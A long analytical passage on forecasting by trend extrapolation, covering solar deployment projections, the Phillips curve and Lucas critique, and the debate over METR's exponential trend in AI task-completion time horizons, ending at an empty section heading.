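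One reason for the difference is that factories make solar panels by the million, while builders assemble a few large reactors on site. *Probabilistic projections of granular energy technology diffusion at subnational level* describes small, modular technologies as spreading and learning faster than large ones. A forecaster could use this pattern in advance. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a 2024 method in which experts rate how complex a technology is and how much customization it needs, and researchers convert the ratings into a rate of cost decline. The resulting ranges largely matched actual costs for solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power. The test covered only three technologies, whose histories were already known, but experts do seem to judge complexity better than future costs.

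Solar power also had decades of subsidy and an unusually concentrated industry. China provided 75% of the growth in deployment in the five years to 2017 and more than 60% of the capacity added in 2025. TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035* credits China's dominance in manufacturing with keeping costs low. This helped keep the trend line straight but also made it depend heavily on one government.

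In 2025 China's government began making solar and wind producers sell their power on the open market, at much lower prices than before. BloombergNEF now expects China to add 243 GW in 2026, down from 383 GW in 2025, and the IEA expects the first fall in worldwide additions in more than a decade. Joule Post also blames an oversupply of electricity around noon, which now affects Brazil and many European countries as well as Asia. The IEA had warned about both government decisions and midday power seven years earlier, when it was projecting that additions would level off at about 100 GW a year. Annual additions instead grew to about 600 GW before the expected fall.

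Both organizations expect growth to resume in 2027, but only to around 630–660 GW a year by 2030, barely above the 2025 level. Given their record, that may well be too low. But this time, extending the old trend line means ignoring a known change in the policy that helped produce it.

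## The Phillips curve and the Lucas critique

The Phillips curve links unemployment to the growth of wages or prices. It had a plausible mechanism and matched data from decades after the period it was fitted to, but it broke down in the 1970s. Economists learned from this how much a change of policy can disrupt a fitted relation.

### A relation that had passed its tests

The mechanism was simple. When few people are unemployed, employers outbid one another for workers and wages rise quickly. When many are unemployed, wages fall only slowly, because workers resist cuts. The relation should therefore be a curve, and Phillips (1958), in *The Relation between Unemployment and the Rate of Change of Money Wage*, fitted one to British data for 1861–1913:

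wage growth = 9.638 × unemployment^(−1.394) − 0.9

Both quantities are percentages. The formula gives wage growth of 2.8% a year at 2% unemployment and none at about 5.5%.

Phillips then compared the curve with later years. From 1925 to 1929 unemployment averaged 10.94%, at which the curve predicts that wages fall 0.56% a year, and they actually fell 0.60%. In each year from 1953 to 1957, the curve came within 0.2 percentage points of actual wage growth, once he allowed for a seven-month delay. He chose that delay after seeing the data, which makes the curve look more accurate, but the curve itself came from data at least forty years older.

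Phillips made one exception to the curve, for years during or just after a very rapid rise in import prices. In 1951, after the devaluation of sterling and the outbreak of the Korean War, wages rose by 10.5%, twice what the curve gives.

### The menu and the warnings

Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow drew an American version of the Phillips curve in 1960, relating unemployment to price inflation. They assumed that productivity grew by 2.5% a year, so wages could rise that fast without pushing up prices. On their curve, stable prices required 5–6% unemployment, while 3% unemployment came with 4–5% inflation. They called the curve a "menu of choice".

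The American evidence was much weaker than the British evidence. Hoover (2014), in *The Genesis of Samuelson and Solow's Price-Inflation Phillips Curve*, shows that Samuelson and Solow could have drawn their curve from three rough points for the post-war years. They had found the longer record discouraging, with "points all over the place". They also warned that policy in the next few years might shift the curve. But Schwarzer, in *Samuelson and Solow on the Phillips Curve and the "Menu of Choice"*, quotes Solow's recollection that when Samuelson asked him whether the economy could really move back and forth along such a curve, he was inclined to believe it could.

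Historians disagree about how much this influenced governments. Humphrey (1986) writes that the curve was widely read as a stable, enduring trade-off. Forder (2010), in *Economists on Samuelson and Solow on the Phillips curve*, denies that the 1960 paper presented it that way, and Hoover thinks its influence on policy in the 1960s is largely a myth. Whether or not anyone used the curve to choose between inflation and unemployment, the relation could fail if people came to expect a different rate of inflation.

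Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps independently gave that warning in the late 1960s. Workers care about what their wages will buy. If prices rise faster than workers expect, firms can afford to hire more people, and workers accept wages that are worth less than they think, so unemployment falls. Once workers expect the higher inflation, they demand wages to match, and unemployment returns to what Friedman called its natural rate. He guessed that the initial effects would last two to five years and that full adjustment would take a couple of decades.

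Friedman thought Phillips had implicitly assumed that everyone would keep expecting stable prices whatever happened. His counterexample was Brazil, which had cut inflation from over 75% a year to about 45%. Unemployment rose sharply at first, because wages were still rising at a pace suited to the earlier inflation. A curve drawn for a country with stable prices could not describe 45% inflation with rising unemployment.

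According to Econlib, average American inflation rose from about 2.5% in the 1960s to about 7% in the 1970s, while unemployment rose from about 4% to above 6%. The 1960 curve would have put inflation at roughly zero at that unemployment rate.

This was a qualified success for Friedman and Phelps. Their argument explains why higher inflation brought no lasting fall in unemployment, but not why unemployment rose. The Congressional Budget Office later estimated that the unemployment rate compatible with steady inflation had risen from 5.3% in 1950 to 6.3% in 1978. The jump in oil prices in 1973 and 1974 also raised import costs, and Phillips had excluded years with sharp rises in import costs from his original claim.

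Someone who insisted on a mechanism in 1960 could have accepted the Phillips curve, since employers compete for scarce workers. That mechanism left out expected inflation, which had not varied enough in the main period of the data for anyone to notice the omission.

### Lucas's argument worked through

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas turned this failure into a general argument. The equations in an economic model summarize people's decisions. Those decisions depend on what people expect, and what they expect depends on policy. A change in policy will therefore change the equations. A change in policy, behaviour or technology that alters a fitted relation is called a regime change, and the resulting shift in the data is called a structural break.

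A small model shows how this works. Let the natural rate of unemployment be 5%, and suppose that:

inflation = expected inflation − 0.5 × (unemployment − 5)

The central bank has kept inflation at 2% on average, with random misses in both directions, so people expect 2%:

inflation = 2 − 0.5 × (unemployment − 5) = 4.5 − 0.5 × unemployment

An economist who fits a line to these years will find an intercept of 4.5 and a slope of −0.5, and will forecast well with it. The line pairs 3% unemployment with 3% inflation. The government likes that combination and tells the bank to aim for 3% inflation. Unemployment falls for a while, until people expect 3%:

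inflation = 3 − 0.5 × (unemployment − 5) = 5.5 − 0.5 × unemployment

The intercept has risen to 5.5, and 3% inflation now comes with 5% unemployment. To hold unemployment at 3%, the bank would have to produce, every year, one percentage point more inflation than people expect, so inflation would have to keep rising.

Adding past inflation to the fitted equation doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that under the old policy half of each year's miss carried over into the next, and people knew it:

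expected inflation = 2 + 0.5 × (last year's inflation − 2)

An economist can use this equation to simulate a permanent inflation rate of 4%. In the simulation, expected inflation stays at 3% forever, which implies that unemployment also stays at 3%. But people would not go on expecting 3% inflation if policy kept it at 4%. Lucas notes that most of the major economic models had been used to test Friedman's and Phelps's claim by simulation, and all had seemed to refute it, but he thought those tests were irrelevant.

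The slope can change too. In Lucas's own version, a seller sees the price of one product rise and can't tell whether demand for that product has grown or all prices are rising. The seller attributes only a fraction θ of a surprise to the product itself, and raises output accordingly:

θ = variance of relative prices / (variance of relative prices + variance of the general price level)

If the two variances are equal, θ is one half. If policy becomes more erratic and the variance of the general price level triples, θ falls to a quarter, and the same surprise raises output by half as much as before.

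These errors can be large. Economists had estimated how an investment tax credit affects firms' spending on equipment, assuming that firms thought the credit was permanent. But a firm that expects the credit to disappear has a reason to buy now. For a credit that is typically absent for five years and then available for one, Lucas calculated an effect about 4.5 times as large, though he expected delays in investment to reduce that figure somewhat.

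### Forecasting while the regime lasts

Lucas praised the models' short-term forecasting record, but argued that the features behind it had nothing to do with predicting the effects of a new policy. In the small model, the first line is an excellent guide until the bank's target changes, but it is not invariant, in Woodward's sense, under such a change. The critique therefore applies to a forecaster who uses a trend line to work out what a new policy would do, or who assumes that the policy will stay the same, but it is not an objection to extending the line while the regime lasts.

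Forecasters coped with drift by refitting their equations often, making little use of data from before 1947, and adjusting an equation's intercept when its recent errors all ran in one direction. Lucas represented this practice with a model whose parameters follow a random walk. Such a model can forecast quite accurately in the short term, even though the uncertainty of its predictions grows without limit over the long run. He thought that shifts in production caused by new technology probably also followed a random walk, and Farmer and Lafond later modelled costs in a similar way.

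Lucas accepted that economists could sometimes predict the response to a new policy, but only if the policy followed a stable rule that the public understood and economists had estimated how behaviour varied with such rules in the past. If a government instead made a series of unexplained decisions, people would learn the new pattern slowly and unevenly, and nobody could predict when the old equations would fail.

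### Little sign of it in the data

Economists widely accepted Lucas's argument but found it much harder to show that the problem it describes was common. Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, collected every article in a large citation index that cited Lucas's paper. They found virtually no evidence for the critique and several studies that contradicted it. In their own example, an equation for the British public's demand for money remained stable even though the behaviour of its inputs had changed.

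To address the Lucas critique, economists built models in which people look ahead and plan, so that the equations would still hold when policy changed, but with mixed results. Estrella and Fuhrer (1999) found that some of these models may be less stable when monetary policy changes than older models that rely on past data and fit that data better. Including expectations helps only if people form them in roughly the way the model assumes.

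Evidence for the Lucas critique may be missing partly because the tests are weak. Hendry (2000), in *Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique*, simulated an economy with two variables over 120 periods. Halfway through, he reversed the sign of three of the four coefficients that linked each period to the next, but left the averages of both variables unchanged. Standard tests detected this break in fewer than a quarter of the simulations, even though it reversed most of the economy's responses to a shock. A policymaker using a model fitted to the whole period would have been misled with little warning. Shifts in averages, such as the rise in American inflation in the 1970s, are much easier to detect.

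### When a correct model loses to a naive one

Michael Clements and David Hendry showed that such shifts in averages cause most serious forecast failures, and that after a shift, a causal model can forecast less accurately than a method with no causal content. This is the best theoretical argument against requiring a mechanism before trusting a forecast.

Suppose some quantity grows by 5% a year, apart from random shocks with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and a model correctly predicts this rate from the quantity's drivers. Something outside the model then lowers growth to 2%. The naive forecast is that next year's growth will equal this year's. The table gives the typical error of each forecast (the square root of the average squared error) in percentage points.

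| Forecast for | Causal model | Repeat the latest growth |
|---|---|---|
| a year before the shift | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| the first year of lower growth | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| later years, until someone corrects the model | 3.2 | 1.4 |

Neither method predicts the shift. The naive forecast is worse in normal times because it carries this year's random shock into next year. After the shift, it recovers within a year, while the causal model keeps forecasting 5%. For a shift smaller than one percentage point, the causal model would still do better.

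Hendry cites a test of the Norwegian central bank's economic model that found this pattern. Over a single stretch of twelve quarters, the bank's model, which was given the true future values of its inputs, did well, and a naive method that repeated the latest change did worst. When the researchers split the same period into three stretches of four quarters, more of the forecasts started just after a break, and the naive method came first more often than any other.

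But extending a long trend line differs from repeating the latest growth rate. A line fitted to six years of data has a fixed slope, so it would miss a sudden change for the same reason as the causal model. The result is therefore better evidence for relying on recent data after a break, as with the steeper line that did well in Ajeya Cotra's case, than for trusting straight lines. Repeating the latest growth rate also has the greatest advantage over short horizons, so the result is little evidence for a ten-year extrapolation.

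Hendry also uses the result against the Lucas critique. If people learn that they can't beat simple adaptive forecasts, they will use them too. The way they form expectations then won't change when policy does, and neither will the equations that include it. That would help explain why Ericsson and Irons found so little evidence for the critique. Even so, policymakers couldn't keep unemployment low by accepting a higher but steady rate of inflation. If people in the small model always expect last year's inflation to continue, holding unemployment at 3% adds a percentage point to inflation every year.

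Hendry doesn't want to discard causal models either. A model that forecasts badly because of an unrelated shift can still correctly describe how people respond to a tax. After changes in purchase tax upset the forecasts of a model of consumer spending, British economists added terms to account for them. Those terms later predicted the effects of introducing value-added tax, and of doubling it in 1979.

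### Possible regime changes in AI

Lucas and Hendry wrote about national economies, so applying their arguments to AI is an analogy. The people whose behaviour might change are mainly staff at AI laboratories, who respond to tests, regulations and one another.

One such change may already be under way. Becker suspects that the tasks that matter most for METR's time horizon increasingly resemble the tasks on which labs train their models. Work that a computer can check easily is convenient for both measurement and training. He thinks the measured gains are real but cover a shrinking share of all tasks, and that a more representative set would show slower progress. If he is right, the relation between the time horizon and general ability is changing, even if the trend line stays straight or steepens. To notice this, a forecaster would have to compare progress on METR's tasks with progress on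 work that is hard to grade, or on new tasks unlike those used in training. Becker adds that companies could later redirect their training to other fields. Progress on software might then slow even if spending did not fall.

A regulation could instead change one of the drivers. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that provide substantial computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese laboratories had been using Nvidia chips in other countries. If the rule works, a line that plots the ability of Chinese models against time will overestimate their ability. A formula that predicts ability from computing power could still hold if the forecaster enters the lower amount. The same would be true if investment fell.

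Lucas's argument suggests that the formula might change as well. Laboratories that expect chips to stay scarce have more reason to develop methods that need fewer of them. A forecaster could track how much computing power Chinese laboratories use and how far their models trail American ones on the same tests. If computing power falls and the gap widens as the formula predicts, only the driver has changed. If the gap stays the same despite the fall, the laboratories have probably found better methods, unless they are using uncounted chips. METR's line might show no effect in either case, because it follows the world's best models, which are mostly American.

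Agreed limits would restrict AI ability directly. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories set limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and move past each one only after demonstrating adequate safeguards. If laboratories adopted the proposal and kept to it, ability would stop rising with computing power whenever a limit was in force, and would rise in steps as laboratories met the safety requirements.

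OpenAI suggested basing the limit on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, and that using it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards for successful attempts. If he is right, the limit would change the relation between perplexity and ability. Evidence of this would be new models clustering just short of the limit while their scores on other tests kept rising.

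Progress could also speed up before a limit takes effect. Firms buy equipment early when they expect a tax credit to end, and laboratories that expect a limit next year would have a similar reason to train sooner. A forecaster who extrapolated then would be using the line's steepest stretch just before it flattened.

A change of pace would be slow to show up in METR's line alone. If the doubling time lengthened from 3.6 months to seven, the old line would pull ahead of the new one by about 0.13 doublings a month. In Cotra's case, the upper end of the 95% interval for the new model was 5.5 times the estimate. With intervals that wide, the old line would stay within the range for a single new model for about 18 months. The change would show up sooner across several models, and it might show up in data on computing power or training methods before the line moved.

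## METR's time-horizon line and the forecast that it would flatten

On 4 February 2026, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania posted an analysis of METR's data in which AI time horizons had already passed their fastest growth and might soon level off. Sixteen days later, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours, more than twice the maximum of the researchers' main curve. The new model also made Ajeya Cotra's January forecast look too low, but for a different reason, since she had started from the long-run trend.

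### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first measures each task's length by hiring professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to finish it as quickly as they can, then taking the geometric mean of the successful times. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people have about five years of experience on average but little or no background on the particular project. A "two-hour task" is therefore one that a new hire or a freelancer could finish in two hours. For 29% of the 228 tasks that Fithian re-analysed, METR had no valid human time and used an expert's estimate.

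METR then runs each AI model six times on every task, and an automatic scorer marks each attempt as a success or a failure. A logistic curve summarizes the results for one model:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (task length / h)^β)

The model has a 50% chance of success when the task length equals h, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 0.8, the model has a 25% chance of completing an eight-hour task. Its chance reaches 80% only on tasks of 21 minutes or less.

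GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but its chance of success varied widely between tasks of roughly that length. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The trend line comes from a second step, which plots the logarithm of h against release date for the best models of their time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, fitted a straight line to models released from 2019 to early 2025 and found that h doubled every 207 days, or about seven months. The fit was close, with an R² of 0.98. The 80% horizon was four to six times shorter but doubled every 204 days. If the trend continued, h would reach one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030.

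### Whether the line has held

The doubling time had begun to shorten in 2024, before METR published this line. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Thomas Kwa of METR wrote that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months after his paper. That is a doubling about every three and a half months, whereas a seven-month doubling time would have produced growth by a factor of 2.4.

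METR's update of 20 November 2026 used a new set of tasks because the best models had nearly exhausted the old one. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal reports that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months and that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks about a work week long.

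Growth is still exponential, but faster than the original line predicted. The best model of late 2025 had a horizon of about five hours. Doubling every seven months, as on the original line, would bring that to 16 hours a year later, and doubling every 3.6 months would bring it to 50. The measured figure is roughly 40. Someone who trusted the line fitted in March 2025 would have correctly expected progress to continue, but would have underestimated the horizon by a factor of about 2.5 after only one year. Someone who insisted on waiting for a mechanism would have had no forecast, and someone who expected a plateau would have been much further off.

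Part of the speed-up could come from the flat stretch that Fithian found in the scale between 2 and 30 minutes, which a model can cross quickly by improving only a little. GPT-4, released in 2023, had a horizon of about four minutes, and by early 2025 the best models had horizons of more than half an hour. Steady progress in ability would have looked like an acceleration during those two years. But horizons kept doubling quickly after they passed 30 minutes, so the flat stretch can't explain the pace since then. Another possible cause is that AI now speeds up AI research, which METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined at one company.

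The new tasks make the comparison with earlier years less certain. Most of the longer tasks had no human timing, so a systematic error in METR's staff estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. If the staff overestimated how long people would need for the longest tasks, recent horizons are too high and the doubling time is too short. Kwa raised this possibility before the update, crediting a colleague, Tom Cunningham.

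### The forecast of a plateau

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) disputes a claim in METR's original paper. METR had fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts out exponential and ends flat, and found that its inflection point was far in the future. The inflection point is where growth begins to slow. Ge and colleagues refitted the curve to 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper.

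A sigmoid is symmetrical, so it reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. The forecast's curve passed close to GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, after the inflection, so its ceiling was below five hours. In December METR had already estimated 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, though with a 95% interval from under two hours to over twenty. The interval for Opus 4.6 was also very wide, but even its lower end, 5.3 hours, was above the ceiling. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that it could no longer measure reliably above 16 hours.

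The sigmoid had fit the data much better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340. Since horizons are in minutes, these correspond to typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. But this comparison could not show which curve would forecast better, for reasons that Ge and colleagues partly acknowledged.

Ge and colleagues measured errors in minutes rather than in logarithms of minutes. Predicting half of the true value gives a squared error of 1 for a model with a two-minute horizon and about 4,700 for GPT-5. The score therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models and hardly at all on the first five years of data. METR had fitted its line to logarithms, where an error by a factor of two counts the same at any horizon length. Only Ge and colleagues' curve had been fitted to minimize errors in minutes, so the comparison favored it.

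Both scores also measure how well each curve matches the data it was fitted to. The sigmoid has an extra parameter, the ceiling, which can be adjusted to follow the most recent points. Nordhaus's formula for technology costs had the same advantage in the hindcasts, where it fitted the past well but forecast badly.

Even with the right scale and fresh data, early bending is hard to detect. A sigmoid that has reached a fraction f of its ceiling equals 1 − f times the exponential it began as. At a tenth of the ceiling, it is 10% below the exponential. At the inflection point, it is half the exponential's value, and Kwa says that METR's error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction. A single AI model at the inflection point would therefore look much like one still on the exponential. METR gives a similar reason for not fitting sigmoids: with data from only the left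 side of the curve, small changes in the data produce very different ceilings.

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, confirmed the problem with a more careful statistical model. Four shapes of progress fitted the data up to GPT-5.2 about equally well. The straight line reached a one-month horizon in September 2028 and an accelerating curve reached it in November 2027, while a levelling curve almost never did. A METR researcher replied that data from before 2024 would rule out some of the shapes. Moss added those data, and the fits were still close. So in February 2026 the straight line had no real advantage in the data over a curve that was about to flatten, and people who preferred the line did so by default.

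### A plateau with a mechanism

Ge and colleagues also had a causal story, in which AI ability is a product of two technologies. Base ability comes from larger models and more data. Reasoning ability comes from training models to work through problems step by step, as OpenAI's o1 did from September 2024:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base ability and reasoning each follow their own sigmoid, and the constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. The estimated inflection dates were 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, base ability had begun to slow just as reasoning became the main source of progress, which made total progress look like a single exponential. The projection stayed close to METR's line until about July 2026 and then flattened.

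The squared error of this model was 204, compared with 2,875 for a version with exponentials in place of the sigmoids and 512 for one with flexible curves called splines. These errors are only weak evidence of which shape is right, because Ge and colleagues fitted all three versions to individual task results and then scored them on horizons. That is why the splines had a larger error than the sigmoids, even though a flexible curve can match most shapes and would normally fit past data at least as well as a rigid one.

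The product of sigmoids predicts that progress will slow down in stages on a logarithmic plot unless a new technology arrives. While both technologies are young, their growth rates add up. When the first matures, only the second rate is left, and when the second matures too, growth stops. METR's November figures don't show such a slowdown, but they come only five months after the second inflection date, and the doubling time covers more than those five months.

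Ge and colleagues expected a plateau "unless significant breakthroughs happen", but they didn't say what would count as a breakthrough. If progress continues, a defender of the model can always say there must have been one, which makes the account easy to vary in Deutsch's sense. The pattern it relies on has occurred before, though. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes the airspeed record as three or four generations of engine, each of which improved until it reached its limits and a better one replaced it. The record stopped rising at about 3,500 km/h because nobody wanted to pay for the next generation.

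The paper set out to show that forecasts of exponential growth were fragile, and it called continued exponential growth plausible. It was right that METR's data couldn't rule out a bend. Alexander nevertheless ranked it first in his "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame", ahead of the solar projections, because it placed the bend just when the analysis was done.

### Cotra's two forecasts

In January, Cotra's median forecast for the time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, only slightly above the long-run trend, and her 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and 40 hours. After the Opus 4.6 result, with ten months of the year left, she concluded that 24 hours was no longer a plausible median. Of the 19 METR tasks that would take people more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least once but only four reliably. Cotra now guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year,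 if anyone could still measure them.

The November result is between her two forecasts. A time horizon of 40 hours in late November, doubling every 3.6 months, would reach a little over 50 hours at the end of December. That is above her January range and about half her March guess, unless models that METR hadn't yet tested were much better. She seems to have overcorrected after one surprising data point. A line fitted only to the recent, faster data would have been more accurate than both of her forecasts. Starting from five hours in November 2025 and doubling every four months, it gives about 40 hours a year later.

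Cotra had another reason to expect time horizons above the trend line. A person debugging one program has to keep everything in mind at once, but a month-long project usually splits into parts that different people can do. If so, an AI that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might manage much larger projects by dividing them up. She thought this would probably not work fully, because dividing a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months. METR's definition excludes the simplest case of such division, since it counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

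### The arithmetic of the Lindy rule

A forecaster who knows nothing about a trend's causes still needs to estimate how long it will last. One way to do this is the Lindy rule, which Alexander illustrates with geysers. A visitor who reads that one geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago and another erupted ten minutes ago should expect the second to erupt sooner, because the visit is unlikely to fall in the last hour of the first geyser's cycle, which is at least 100,000 years long.

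The same reasoning gives a formula. Suppose that a trend is T years old and that an observer has arrived at a random point in its life. The fraction of its life already past is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The trend will last at least t more years only if that fraction is below T/(T + t), so:

chance of lasting at least t more years = T / (T + t)

Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, which makes the trend seven years old in 2026. Under the formula, its chance of lasting at least two more years is 7/9, or 78%. The chance falls to one half at seven more years, which is therefore the median forecast. He calls this the average, but the formula's average is infinite because a few trends last enormously long.

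The 22% is less exact than it looks. The table shows how it changes with the start date and with an assumption about how long trends last in general. The formula assumes in advance that a trend is as likely to last 1–2 years in total as 10–20 years. If the shorter range is ten times as likely as the longer one, the forecaster should square the survival chance, as in the last column.

| Start of the trend | Age in early 2026 | Ends within two years | Ends within two years if short lives are more common |
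|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, when Alexander thinks rapid progress had begun | 9 years | 18% | 33% |
| 2019, the start of METR's line | 7 years | 22% | 40% |
| 2024, when the line seems to have steepened | 2 years | 50% | 75% |

Alexander's wording supports the last row. He says the time until a mysterious trend changes shape should be about the time since its last change, and METR's line changed shape around 2024. He could reply that the trend he means is rapid AI progress, which didn't change. That choice is reasonable, but his rule doesn't require it.

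The rule gives the chance that a trend will end, and it counts speeding up as an end as well as slowing down. Seven-month doubling, for example, ended because progress sped up. Someone who hears "a 22% chance of ending within two years" will probably take it as the chance that AI disappoints, but part of that 22% is the chance that progress accelerates further.

The assumption that people encounter a trend at a random point in its course is also doubtful. Visitors may pass a geyser at any time, but METR drew its line because progress had already become striking, and the Pennsylvania team analysed the line because it had become famous. If people tend to notice trends late, the rule makes them too confident that those trends will continue.

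The rule's success so far is weak evidence for it. The rule gives a seven-year-old trend a 90% chance of lasting another nine months, so almost any sensible method would have passed that test. Moore's first forecast shows what the rule lacks. In 1965 he extended a trend that was about six years old by another ten. The rule would have given the trend a 38% chance of lasting that long, but Moore had reason to be more confident because he had checked for physical obstacles and found none. Alexander prefers understanding the process where possible, so he would agree with Moore's approach. He thinks a smart engineer could have worked out in advance where jet engines would reach their limit.

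### Mechanisms for the line

Some researchers have tried to explain time horizons from below. Their accounts can be tested wherever they predict something that the trend line doesn't.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed the simplest in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Suppose that an AI has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, as measured in human working time. Its chance of surviving then halves with every additional h minutes, as the amount of a radioactive substance does:

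chance of success = 2^(−task length / h)

If a model fails at a constant rate over the length of a task, its 50% time horizon is a half-life. It should then succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long, because 2^(−0.32) is about 0.8. Kwa, West and colleagues had found that the 80% horizon was a quarter to a sixth of the 50% horizon. Models do somewhat worse on short tasks, and better on long ones, than they would at a constant failure rate.

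Ord changed his mind in 2026 and concluded that the failure rate probably declines as a task goes on. This could happen if a model that gets through the early stages has understood the problem. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that METR's success curves can't show this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. Suppose that half of all tasks have a half-life of 8 hours and the rest 30 minutes, each with a constant failure rate. As tasks get longer, the hard ones fail first, so the successes are mostly easy ones. The overall success rate falls to 80% at 20 minutes and to 50% at about 90 minutes. That ratio of 4.5 is within METR's range, even though no task has a declining failure rate.

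Repeated attempts at the same task could distinguish the two explanations. If differences between tasks matter most, a model's attempts at the same task should usually have the same result. All of a model's attempts at a task did have the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if attempts were independent. Zhao cites an anonymous analysis that corrected for this and found failure rates rising during a task.

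That correction still assumes that the first hour of an eight-hour task is as difficult as a one-hour task. Zhao tested this with two openly available reasoning models on tasks whose steps a computer could check. In all four experiments, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the first half, which was the same in both versions, so the assumption did not hold for those models. The largest cause seemed to be the longer lists that the models had to read, which accounted for about half of the effect on the second model.

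None of these results explains why the horizon doubles over time. A related model does. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) uses an argument from Sinha and colleagues in which a task has n independent steps and the AI fails each with probability ε. Its chance of completing the task is (1 − ε)^n. Setting this to one half gives:

n ≈ 0.69 / ε

With a 1% error rate per step, the AI has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps, and with 0.5%, one of 138 steps. Each halving of the error rate doubles the horizon. Error tends to fall as a power law in computing power, which has grown exponentially, so the horizon should grow exponentially as well. By then, gains in accuracy can look tiny, but going from 99.8% to 99.9% per step still doubles the length of task that an AI can finish.

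This model correctly predicts that 50% and 80% horizons double at the same rate. That is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because METR derives both horizons from one curve with two parameters, and Kwa says they aren't fully independent. The model also inherits the mistaken prediction that the 80% horizon is about one third of the 50% horizon. Its more useful predictions are about what would change the trend. If computing power grew more slowly, the line should become less steep. If errors could not fall below 0.1% per step, the 50% horizon would stop growing at about 690 steps. If models learned to notice and repair their own mistakes, fewer errors would be fatal and the line would steepen. Kwa mentions a similar argument that an AI able to do everything people do would have an infinite horizon, so growth must eventually become faster than exponential.

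But the model didn't predict the speed-up of 2024 and 2025. Explaining it requires the added assumption that errors began to fall faster, and the usual explanation for that is a new kind of training data. Laboratories train AI models by reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check, and they can generate many of these tasks. Some forecasters who held this view expected the pace to slow in 2026 or 2027, when such training would take up a large part of the computing budget and could no longer grow faster than the rest. METR's November figures show no sign of a slowdown so far.

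If training data explains the trend, progress should be uneven, with models improving most where computers can grade the work. METR's November tests are consistent with this. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kwa adds that horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. But METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at different levels, which suggests a more general cause than training on checkable software tasks.

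### Objections to the measurement

A mechanism for the line is of little use if the line reflects how METR built its test. The shortage of long tasks is the most serious practical problem. A statistician who works with METR wrote in a reply to Moss that only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had human times. He recalled that for tasks with both a human time and an estimate, only about 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three. METR replies that it cares mainly about the slope. Its tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, so even large errors in individual times hardly affect the doubling time. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis supports this, but leaves open one bias that outsiders can't check. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, the long tasks would look shorter than they are and the doubling time would be wrong.

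The choice of curve affects the estimates for individual models more than the overall trend. METR (2026) found that reasonable alternatives would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Excluding the publicly available tasks would cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%. At the current pace, a 35% cut delays the trend by only a little over two months.

The 80% horizons are much less certain. Moss estimated 0.8 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with METR's 15, because some tasks are far harder than others of the same length. The statistician who replied had built a similar model, and his figures for recent AIs were about twice METR's. He suspected that Moss had mistaken noise in METR's time estimates for real differences in difficulty.

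Noise in the data has little effect on the slope, but changing the definition of the horizon can change it substantially. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses METR's data to find the longest tasks on which a model is more reliable than the people METR tested. People also fail more often on long tasks, so this is an easier standard than a fixed 50% success rate. By this measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. Both trends are straight lines through the same test results, and a forecaster has to decide which one measures something that matters.

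Fithian objects to the logarithmic scale but doesn't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. METR estimates horizons without using release dates, so its method can't have forced the points onto a line. Kwa concedes that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work that AI can take over. The remaining failures may be more complicated and take people longer to fix.

### Time horizons inside companies

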